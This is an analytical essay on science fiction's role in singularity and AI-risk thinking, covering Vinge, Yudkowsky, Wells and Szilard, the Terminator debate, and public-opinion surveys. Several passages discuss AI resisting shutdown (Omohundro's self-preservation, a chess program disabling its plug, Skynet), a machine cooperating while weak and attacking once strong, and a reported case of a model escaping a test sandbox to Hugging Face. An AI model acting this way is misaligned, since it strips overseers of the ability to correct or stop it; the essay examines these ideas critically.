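In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped found the World Transhumanist Association, published a history of transhumanist thought. He traces it to the Enlightenment and then to British scientists of the 1920s, such as J. B. S. Haldane, who predicted that people would take control of their own genetics. After the Second World War, Bostrom writes, the crimes of Hitler and Stalin made attempts to plan new societies look dangerous, and optimists put their hopes in technology instead. He says transhumanist themes were then discussed mainly in science fiction, and names Clarke, Asimov, Heinlein and the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem.

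As an insider, Bostrom was well placed to judge where the discussion took place, but his judgement doesn't show who influenced whom, and his own account includes a good deal of nonfiction from the same years. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957. In 1962 the American physics teacher Robert Ettinger proposed freezing the dead until doctors could revive them. Ettinger credited a story for this idea, though not one by any of Bostrom's four authors. As a boy he had read Neil R. Jones's "The Jameson Satellite" (1931), in which a professor's body orbits the Earth for forty million years until aliens with machine bodies revive his brain and give him a body like theirs.

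In a 1980 article on telepresence, the use of remote-controlled hands to work at a distance, Minsky wrote that his first vision of a remote-controlled economy came from Heinlein's "Waldo", whose hero invents such hands. This influence had nothing to do with Mike or with intelligent machines. Minsky mainly influenced Clarke, rather than the other way round. He advised on *2001*, and Clarke put him in the novel.

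Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularise the singularity after Vinge, opens *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with the fiction that shaped him, the Tom Swift Jr. series, about a boy inventor who always escapes from trouble by having an idea. Kurzweil also contributed a chapter on speech recognition to *HAL's Legacy* (1997), in which scientists compared HAL with real computers. There he used Clarke's fictional computer as a yardstick for a technology he had already been working on for years.

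Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in *Mind Children* (1988) that a surgeon could copy a living brain into a computer piece by piece. He had earlier written about intelligent machines for *Analog*, the magazine formerly called *Astounding*, so he had ties to science fiction publishing, but no acknowledgement of a debt to Clarke or Heinlein has turned up. The most striking resemblance is between the Memory Banks of Clarke's Diaspar and the transhumanist plan to scan a brain and run it on a computer. No acknowledged debt has turned up there either, though Clarke may well have given somebody the idea. But Clarke and Vinge both acknowledged Stapledon, so some of what Clarke shares with later writers may come from Stapledon.

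The Extropians, the group around More's magazine, resemble Heinlein's rebels in their politics. Their early principles included "spontaneous order", meaning order that arises without planning, which More later replaced with "open society". The resemblance doesn't show that Heinlein influenced them, and the libertarian fiction More praises in his obituary of Vinge is Vinge's own. Clarke was familiar to at least some people on transhumanist mailing lists, one of whom summarised "Dial F for Frankenstein" there in 1997.

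### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that talk about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, including Good, Minsky, Moravec, More, Bostrom and the novelists David Brin and Gregory Benford. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list in September 1998.

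In a 1998 exchange of posts, Hal Finney questioned whether posthuman minds would be beyond our understanding in the way that we are beyond an insect's (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He noted that insects predict us fairly well in the ways that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice have thrived on human beings. People might likewise foresee some of what a superhuman mind would do without understanding its thoughts.

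Hanson attacked the claim about speed. Economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century, yet growth had hardly changed. So he saw no direct relationship between the speed of thought and the speed of progress.

Hanson also disputed an argument of Yudkowsky's. Suppose that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Hanson replied that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the time hardware took to double in speed. He also didn't think that doubling the number of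 researchers would halve that time.

The disagreement depends on an assumption in Yudkowsky's sum, that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one took twice as much work as the last, the faster researchers would only keep pace, and speed would still double every two years. If each took one and a half times as much, the series would add up to eight years instead of four. Good's fourth step has the same gap, and only evidence about how quickly research gets harder can fill it. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum as an illustration, and added that with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and a computer as powerful as a brain, he thought he could produce a superhuman intelligence in five years.

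Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the resulting progress would be harder to understand than any before. Among the possible outcomes, he ranked a very sudden change first and no singularity second, the latter because people never learn to manage complicated software. Hanson then gave up. He thought Vinge's singularity meant only "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge wasn't willing to defend his opinions about when or how fast.

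Hanson's complaint seems fair to me, though limited. Vinge's two claims are easier to accept than the intelligence explosion and much less alarming, since they would be true even if the changes that followed took two centuries.

Fiction appears in these posts mostly in comparisons. Damien Sullivan argued that firms and markets were already superhuman intelligences, because no single person understands a whole Boeing 747, and that the singularity might therefore be behind us. He compared the West to the privileged outer regions of Vinge's galaxy and the market to a race of shape-changers from *Star Trek*. He also suggested that Banks's Culture has never risen to a higher plane because it has no money.

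### Whether the singularity is a religious idea

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, finds a much older source for these hopes. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he argues that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those writings, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world. They expect a perfect one to replace it soon, where they will live for ever in new and better bodies. In the machine version, the corrupt world is that of flesh, with its slow brains and certain death. Intelligent machines end it, and people enter the new world by copying their minds into computers. Geraci also thinks that such promises win prestige and money for research.

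The pattern is certainly there, and it helps explain why so many people find the idea exciting. But the claim that the idea descends from religion rests mostly on resemblance. A few links are documented. Bostrom describes a religious version of the singularity that goes back to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, though he says it has not caught on with transhumanists. Vinge imagines a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and ends his essay with a remark about God by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Requiring documented links may also be too strict a test here, since people brought up in a Christian country can pick up the plot of the Book of Revelation without ever citing it.

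Religious roots wouldn't make the forecast of an intelligence explosion false, and neither does Vinge's career as a novelist, because how fast machines improve doesn't depend on what people once hoped for. Good and Vinge also don't write much like prophets, since neither promised that anyone would be saved. Good thought the outcome would depend on the machines' aims. Vinge allowed that the singularity might not happen and described what people would see if it didn't.

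Geraci's comparison fits some of the Extropians better. During the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky wrote a parody of the King James Bible in which the singularity reveals itself to each man according to his profession, and sceptics dismiss it as "another apocalypse meme". He evidently knew the comparison and found it funny. But eleven days earlier, in his message about *True Names*, he had asked in earnest whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater" and thereby gave meaning to all its dead ancestors. He looked forward to the person who would write the last line of code and look out on "the Final Dawn". He later abandoned that view and, although he had found his vocation in a book of science fiction, became a leading critic of arguing from stories.

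## Whether science fiction is evidence about the risks of AI

When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people responded by mentioning the Terminator films, Asimov's robots or *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines keep people in capsules and feed their minds an imaginary world. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* named this habit of reasoning from a story as if it had happened.

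People can treat a story as evidence without believing it. Yudkowsky notes that people who had seen the Terminator films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet starts its war. But when he asks people to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they answer, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" He thinks they ask this in the same tone they would use about a nuclear war that had happened on Alpha Centauri.

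### Yudkowsky's premises

Yudkowsky begins by noting that even careful science fiction writers are storytellers first. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than humans defeating an army of robots, but that "it wouldn't be much fun to watch".

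Most films give their heroes a chance against the machines, though short stories have more freedom. Williamson let his humanoids win, and Ellison left his narrator without a mouth. The needs of a story also bias fiction in two directions. A plot needs trouble, as it did in Clarke's Diaspar, and this makes machines look more dangerous than they may be. Writers usually want their heroes to have a chance, and this makes machines look less dangerous. A reader who wanted to correct for the bias wouldn't know which way to adjust.

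Yudkowsky also argues that a story follows one course of events and can't express probabilities. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship with a titanium sword (30 per cent probability), an iron crowbar (20 per cent) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45 per cent). A character can be ignorant, but the author can't write "I don't know" in place of the next event. Cameron filmed a peaceful future for the end of *Terminator 2* but released the film with an uncertain one. Audiences couldn't tell from that choice how likely he thought either future was.

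The novelist William Hertling argues in *The Value of Science Fiction in Understanding the Singularity* (2014) that any one story may be wrong, but somebody who reads many of them gets a fuller understanding of the subject. He compares this to listening to many interviews about the singularity and noticing which ideas are common and which are outliers. That would work if each story were an independent forecast, but writers borrow from one another, as al-Baqqali's version of Brown's joke about the computer and God suggests, and they all need a plot. Reading more stories can't remove a bias that they all share, and Yudkowsky says in a companion essay, *Making History Available*, that fiction differs from reality in systematic ways.

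Yudkowsky also argues that people recall vivid fictional scenes as if they had happened. In his example, viewers of *Star Trek* have seen a few Borg, people whom technology has merged into a single collective. They infer that anyone with a computer linked to their brain will be cold, wear black leather and walk heavily, without asking how they know that such a link makes people less kind.

Yudkowsky caught himself doing something similar. In a discussion about the intelligence explosion, someone cited Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, because its most advanced traveller, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character as if he were real.

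His evidence for the psychology is weaker than his examples. He relies partly on research into priming, in which a glimpse of a word affects a person's later judgements, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many of the more dramatic results. There is better evidence that people overestimate the chance of events they can easily recall. But easy recall doesn't necessarily make a danger seem more likely, since someone who immediately thinks of Arnold Schwarzenegger may take the whole subject less seriously.

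Yudkowsky thinks people make the opposite mistake with history and treat it as a mere story. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983, unlike the film *WarGames*, are evidence about whether to trust a computer with missiles, but the film is easier to remember.

His remaining premise is that stories determine which questions people ask. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. He compares this to asking whether a government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, as if there were no other choices. A discussion that starts from *The Matrix* turns to who would win a war between people and machines, and leaves out how many kinds of mind engineers might build and how much might depend on how those minds start out.

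This seems the strongest of the premises, because it would apply even to people with no bias. Somebody could judge every question perfectly and still go wrong by considering only the questions that film-makers had suggested. But a striking example from philosophy can also limit the questions people consider. Bostrom's AI that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips has probably narrowed many discussions.

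### How much evidence one scenario needs

Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. He treats the future shown in *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, and says that people would need about 98 bits of evidence before it was worth discussing.

A smaller example shows what he means. Suppose a film's future has twenty details, each of which could just as easily have gone the other way. One computer rebels rather than several, for instance, and it attacks openly rather than in secret. Twenty such details allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible futures, and the film shows one of them. If researchers found good evidence for eighteen of the details, four futures would remain, and the film's would have a one in four chance. Settling the other two details in the film's favor would make it certain. Most of the evidence is needed to narrow a million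 futures to four, and people who begin by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" act as if that had already been done.

The details of a real forecast aren't independent or evenly balanced, so the true number of bits would be smaller. For instance, a computer that controls missiles is more likely than other computers to use them. More importantly, people who mention a film seldom mean every detail of it. They may mean only that a machine becomes more powerful than people and turns against them. On the same assumptions, the chance of those two details is one in four before any evidence is gathered, compared with one in a million for the whole film. Neither number is a realistic estimate, but the gap between them shows how someone can reject the film as a forecast and still take the danger seriously.

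### What a story can contribute

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied to Yudkowsky in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* that stories can provide insight even if they can't provide much evidence. By insight he mainly means a possibility that a person had never considered but should have taken seriously. Human beings, unlike a perfect reasoner, haven't already thought of everything. Dai credits a 1992 work of fiction with ideas that greatly influenced his life.

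One of Dai's readers said the T-1000 in *Terminator 2* gave him an early idea of a machine that pursues a goal efficiently. He added that a real one would have killed John Connor as soon as it had a clear line of sight, and that Skynet could have sent a 100-megaton bomb instead. Taking an idea from a film and discarding the plot, as he did, seems the right way to use it.

Dai is also right to say "not much" evidence rather than "none". A story is evidence of a danger only if writers are more likely to write it when the danger is real. Suppose someone puts the chance of a machine revolt at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks stories like *The Terminator* are 1.1 times as likely to appear if the danger is real. The odds become 1.1 to 9, and the chance rises to 10.9 per cent. Even 1.1 may be too high, because Cameron would have had much the same reasons to invent Skynet even if no real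 computer could ever rebel.

H. G. Wells's atomic bombs are the best example of fiction alerting someone to a real danger. A character in *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914) imagines using uranium and thorium to carry "the energy to light a city for a year" in one hand. Wells's bombs burn for days instead of exploding all at once, and they destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that it made a great impression on him, but "I didn't regard it as anything but fiction". In September 1933, in London, he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called the idea of industrial atomic energy moonshine. As Szilard crossed Southampton Row, it occurred to him that if an atom that absorbed one neutron released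 two, a large enough mass of such atoms could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent the following spring and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

Szilard names the book himself, so its influence on him is well documented, but it was narrow. The novel didn't teach him any physics, and Rutherford's remark was what set him thinking. Wells had himself taken the idea from science. A reviewer in May 1914, reprinted in Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, suggested that Frederick Soddy's book on radium had inspired him. Wells gave Szilard a picture of the consequences, which made him cautious as soon as he had reason to think a bomb was possible. A reader in 1914 had no such reason. Wells had also invented a gravity-blocking substance for *The First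 Men in the Moon* (1901), and that reader could not have told from the two novels which invention to worry about.

Another of Dai's readers pointed out that thought experiments are invented too. Nobody had to build the chess program that disables its own plug to see why it would do so. But whoever proposes a thought experiment states the assumptions, so anyone can change one and check whether the conclusion still follows, whereas the writer of a story decides what happens. If the operator were certain to fail to pull the plug, for example, the program would have no reason to disable it.

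Some stories contain a thought experiment that would still work without the story. Susan Calvin's warning about the falling weight in "Little Lost Robot" would be just as good without Calvin, the radiation or the missing robot. Most of *The Terminator* leaves little to argue from without its characters and plot. The operators' attempt to unplug Skynet is an exception, though Omohundro argues the point better.

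A contributor to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *The Necessary Tension between Science Fiction and Anthropology* reached a similar conclusion in another field. A friend was teaching Ursula Le Guin's novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* in a course on gender in different cultures, and the contributor wondered why students should spend a week or two on an imaginary society when they could be reading about real ones. The two agreed that fiction might be a way into a difficult topic, but the contributor thought anthropologists should never accept it as evidence. That rule is easier for anthropologists to follow than for people who worry about superhuman machines, because anthropologists have real societies to study.

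### Whether the danger is like *The Terminator*

In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked his guest, Kelsey Piper, whether that kind of threat was real. Piper, who writes about the risks of AI, said those risks didn't look much like *The Terminator*, and made fun of stories in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity".

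In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger skluug argued that people should acknowledge the resemblance. Skluug begins by admitting to having no relevant expertise. The post bases its case for concern on two claims, that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skluug thinks the same two claims make the *Terminator* films believable.

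Piper's description also gets Skynet wrong. Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and it shows no loathing for anyone. That motive is close to the instrumental self-preservation that Omohundro described. skluug thinks that advocates deny the resemblance for fear of sounding silly, and that this backfires. When they say the danger is nothing like the film and then describe something that sounds exactly like it, listeners wonder what they are hiding.

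The post is right about the hatred, and journalists who reject the comparison have sometimes misremembered the film. In an article arguing that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*, Dylan Matthews of Vox wrote that people had built Skynet to slaughter people. He also described a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems seek influence, as mainly about persuasion. Christiano replied that he counted control of the military as a central example of influence.

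However, skluug slightly overstates the case for Skynet, because neither film gives it a goal that its survival would serve. HAL, whom the post also mentions, is a better match because he kills to protect a mission.

The films are much more misleading about what happens after the machine attacks. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that *The Matrix* brings to mind armies of robots and a long struggle, when a machine far cleverer than people might win almost at once. The Terminator films have the same fault. skluug concedes that the war in *The Terminator* is a roughly fair fight, in which the machines never do anything especially clever, because otherwise there would be no film. skluug argues that the real danger would therefore be "worse than Terminator".

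That answer doesn't address the practical problem. Someone who relied on the films would worry about robots with guns and expect to have decades to organise a resistance. If Yudkowsky is right about how capable the machine would be, there would be no resistance, and the outcome would depend on what its makers had done before they switched it on. The best reply to Yglesias was probably that Skynet has a realistic reason for attacking but fights an unrealistic war.

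At the end of the post, skluug writes that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really do so. This doesn't follow, since Wells wrote about Martians invading Surrey because an invasion makes a good story. The evidence about whether real machines will resist being switched off comes from arguments like Omohundro's and experiments like those of Schlatter and his colleagues, and its strength doesn't depend on Cameron's films.

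### The charge that AI risk is only science fiction

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They answer a common objection in the book's online material, on a page called *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*. They write, "Science fiction authors aren't prophets, but they also aren't anti-prophets", so something isn't less likely to happen because a novelist has described it.

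Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the letter that Einstein and Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, urging the United States to try to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Roosevelt could have remembered the idea from Wells and dismissed it as science fiction, but he set up a committee on uranium. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should nearly always ignore fiction and examine the technology itself. This is sound advice for judging whether a forecast is true, but their example weakens it as advice about what to read, because Szilard kept his patent secret after reading Wells.

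A more careful version of the objection is that exciting stories spread whether or not they are true, so a story's popularity is weak evidence for it. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that predictions of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than accounts of AI as a useful tool. He is surely right, and this is a good reason not to judge the danger by how many people predict it. But it only removes one bad argument for the danger, and the better arguments still need an answer.

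Ball was writing after new warnings from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In the late summer of 2026 Jacob Coxon, who was leaving the company, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who worked there, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Andrew Ng, who helped to launch the research group Google Brain, called such warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. The investor Steve Eisman said that "this whole Terminator thing is garbage". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", though he accepts that AI poses many risks and defends Coxon against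 personal attacks.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, has used the label repeatedly. TechSpot reported in January 2026 that he blamed well-respected people for spreading a "science fiction narrative", though he then thought it too simplistic to dismiss their views entirely. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that in July he urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that had not materialised. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that by September he was saying "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday.

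A 0 per cent chance is also a forecast, and it needs evidence as much as Hubinger's does. Taken literally, it needs more, because somebody who truly held Huang's view could never learn that he was wrong. People revise a probability by multiplying the odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Ball complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number and that it seems "plucked out of thin air". A rough personal estimate can be reasonable, but other people can't weigh it until they know the reasons behind it.

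Some critics judge the speaker instead of the claim. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the British AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) advised readers of frightening articles to ask whether the author had hands-on experience of the technology. An author without it, he said, might be no better at predicting the future than Wells or Jules Verne. According to the subheading of Ball's article, working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, so applying both rules would disqualify nearly everybody.

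Wilks mainly criticized Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which he called "much more akin to science fiction" than to philosophy or technical work. He thought he saw HAL's influence in Bostrom's scenario of a machine that cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. But he admitted that Bostrom doesn't mention any science fiction there, so he showed only a resemblance.

Wilks's other objections don't depend on HAL. Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence, dI/dt = O/R, divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the system's resistance to improvement. Wilks calls this decorative mathematics, and there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. He also asks why a superintelligence should keep fixed goals, when people change theirs. Omohundro had suggested that a machine would have reason to avoid changing its goals, because it would then stop pursuing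 its present ones. Wilks suggests that a superintelligence might revere humanity, as people have revered their gods, but this is no better supported than the claims he objects to in Bostrom.

Ball also makes an argument that people can check. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might lead to extinction, he pointed to a real event, when an OpenAI model escaped from a sealed test and got into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She says the operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Her account is a good reason to blame the company and to doubt that the model was beyond control. It is less reassuring about the future, because operators will sometimes fail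 to pay attention, and a more capable model might do more before they noticed.

In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says that the AI industry has exploited a long history of stories about intelligent machines, and that the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities. Yudkowsky said much the same about framing in 2007, from the other side of the debate. But a better frame doesn't settle how dangerous the machines are, because someone who thinks of AI as a product with careless makers instead of a silicon killer still has to ask what the product could do.

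In October 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander debated AI without relying on the films. Pinker argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that models will eventually surpass humans. This seems to answer the point about quantity, because people can rank two systems without an exact scale. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because even a very intelligent machine would have to wait for some of its results. Researchers can study how long that wait would be.

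## How far the films changed public opinion

Stories can persuade people even when they are poor evidence about AI. But knowing the images in the Terminator films, believing what they suggest, and believing it because of the films are three different things. Both admirers and critics of the films tend to assume that they frightened the public, without separating the three.

Surveys can show what people know and believe by asking what they have heard of and what they expect, but they can't show where those beliefs came from. Finding that out takes an experiment, in which researchers show a film to a randomly chosen half of a group, show the other half something unrelated, and compare how far each half's views change. The random choice matters because people who go to see a film about killer robots may already differ from people who don't.

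### Four hopes and four fears

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at the University of Cambridge, published a scheme for sorting what people imagine about AI. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, they went through 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- **Immortality** is the hope that AI will let people live much longer, and **inhumanity** is the fear that they will lose their identity.
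- **Ease** is the hope of a life without work, and **obsolescence** is the fear of becoming redundant.
- **Gratification** is the hope that AI will satisfy people's desires, and **alienation** is the fear that people will stop needing one another.
- **Dominance** is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, and **uprising** is the fear that it will turn against them.

A machine that could fulfil any of these hopes could also bring about the corresponding fear if people lost control of it.

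Clarke's Diaspar fulfils the hopes of immortality, ease and gratification, but its citizens lost much of their humanity when the founders removed their stronger passions. Heinlein's Mike fulfils the hope of gratification as a perfect friend, and the hope of dominance by enabling three conspirators to defeat a planet. But the scheme covers only what people want from machines, so it has no place for Mike's own wish for company.

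The scheme classes both Colossus and Skynet as dominance that ends in uprising, although Colossus rules people to keep the peace and Skynet tries to kill them all. A survey based on the scheme therefore can't show which kind of machine people have in mind.

### What the British had heard and what they expected

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel about the scheme's hopes and fears, and weighted the answers to match the British population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI read a one-sentence version of each. They said whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, then rated from one to ten how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. In the table, only the three scores at the relevant end of each scale count as concern, excitement or a belief that something is likely.

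| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

More people had heard of an AI uprising than thought it likely, as one would expect if many of them knew the story but regarded it as fiction. The reverse was true of dominance, the idea that AI would strengthen the military. At least 12 per cent must have thought this likely without remembering that they had ever heard it. People can evidently form beliefs about AI without a familiar story.

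The wording for an uprising was also very mild: AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Someone who agreed could have been thinking of Asimov's quiet Machines.

Cave and colleagues first asked people to describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. These people may still have got the idea of robots from films, perhaps through newspapers. The researchers say that British tabloids often illustrate even harmless news about AI with a picture of the Terminator. They expected people with lower incomes and less education to see such stories often, but only 39 per cent of this group had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 47 per cent of better-off people.

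### Two American studies

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) looked directly for a link between entertainment and beliefs about AI. They played clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of film students, computer science students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant called such a catastrophe realistic. That person expected a machine brilliant in one way and extremely stupid in another to ruin the world by accident, which is much closer to Bostrom's paperclip machine than to Skynet.

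In the spring of 2020, researchers surveyed 1,222 American adults. About 43 per cent (527) chose killer robots when asked which images of AI came to mind, but only about 19 per cent (228) chose taking over the world when asked what AI can do. More people chose helpful robots (647) on the first question and replacing human jobs (624) on the second.

People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover. But 24 per cent of people who thought entertainment shows AI realistically believed in a takeover, against 19 per cent of those who thought it doesn't.

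Nader and colleagues call this difference statistically significant. However, a standard chi-square test on those two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.19, so chance could easily produce a gap this large. The significance probably comes from the large group with no opinion about realism, who rarely expected a takeover.

Even a solid link would be hard to interpret, since people who already expect a takeover will find a film about one realistic. And among people who took a side, 83 per cent of those who found entertainment realistic were optimistic about AI, compared with 64 per cent of those who found it unrealistic.

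Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, came closer to testing whether science fiction changed opinion. In Good Authority, they describe a 2013 experiment on autonomous weapons, which can decide to kill without a human order and which opponents call "killer robots". The polling firm YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for them. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked half the sample which science fiction films and series on a list they had seen before asking for their views on the weapons, and asked the other half in the reverse order.

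Neither the frightening name nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Carpenter concluded elsewhere that campaigners against the weapons are channelling a fear that people already have, "not manufacturing it".

Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had gone through a list of science fiction titles before being asked about the weapons. In a Hungarian-language review of the research, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, Pintér (2026) adds that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to object than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

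The gap between heavy viewers and everyone else is only a correlation, because people were not randomly assigned to watch more or fewer films. But the researchers did vary the order of the questions, so the extra opposition among fans who were reminded of the films is better evidence that the films themselves affected their answers. This effect may have lasted only a few minutes, and it appeared in only a small part of the sample.

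Other American surveys had mixed results. In a 2015 survey of 1,541 adults described by Pintér, Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee found that people who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of robots and AI, even after allowing for differences such as age. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a national panel in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* and found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. According to Pintér's summary, support was higher among science fiction fans who followed technology news and lower among those who often talked about technology.

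### Whether frightened people choose frightening films

People who already fear AI may choose films about dangerous machines, or remember them better, and this alone could produce the correlations. Suppose that films change nobody's mind and that 20 people in a hundred are afraid of AI. If 60 per cent of the frightened people see a killer-robot film and only 30 per cent of the others do, the audience will be 12 frightened people and 24 others. A third of the viewers will be afraid, compared with one in eight of the people who stayed away (8 of 64). In a survey, viewers would be more than twice as likely as non-viewers to be afraid, although the film had no effect on them.

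Some evidence points to causes other than films. Opposition to autonomous weapons is strongest among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Soldiers presumably have better sources of information about weapons than films. The people who know the uprising story best also don't seem to be the most frightened. In the British survey, more men than women had heard of an uprising (48 per cent to 39), but in the American survey by Nader and colleagues, men were more optimistic than women.

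People's choice of whether to watch the films can't explain everything, though, because the images also reach people who don't watch them. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering. Only 15 liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had referred to it.

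The influence of the films is hard to measure. If nearly everybody has absorbed the image of the Terminator, a survey may find no difference between viewers and non-viewers even though the image has affected both.

The same students could describe terrible futures in detail, sometimes just by naming a film, but their good futures were vague and mostly involved better healthcare or robots that do housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. That may be partly right, but disaster is also easier to write about than contentment, as Clarke found with Diaspar, so more utopian films might not help much. Few students treated the films as forecasts. Most thought they exaggerated real problems, and a few disliked the gloom so much that they came to think better of AI.

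Firms and researchers often blame the films without testing the idea. The IT company SQS asked 2,000 British adults how far away they thought the world was from the technology in films where robots "malfunction and kill humans". According to IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, 62 per cent thought such a future likely or very likely, and SQS blamed films and television for the public's negativity, although its own question had just reminded respondents of such films.

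Few experiments have tested whether films change opinions about AI. Pintér describes one in which 128 engineering students watched films and read an article about people working with robots, after which nearly half thought a technological takeover realistic. He points out that their earlier views can't be determined from the study. He also describes an experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, who showed a representative American sample texts that presented AI as progress or as a Pandora's box, along with pictures that included menacing film AIs. The texts changed people's support for AI, while the pictures had an effect only in combination with a text. A still picture is much weaker than a two-hour film, so this result doesn't rule out an influence from the films themselves.

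Fiction can change political attitudes. In three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* found that dystopian stories made people readier to justify radical and especially violent political action. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, the effect critics of the genre usually expect. Researchers would have to test the Terminator films directly to learn their effects.

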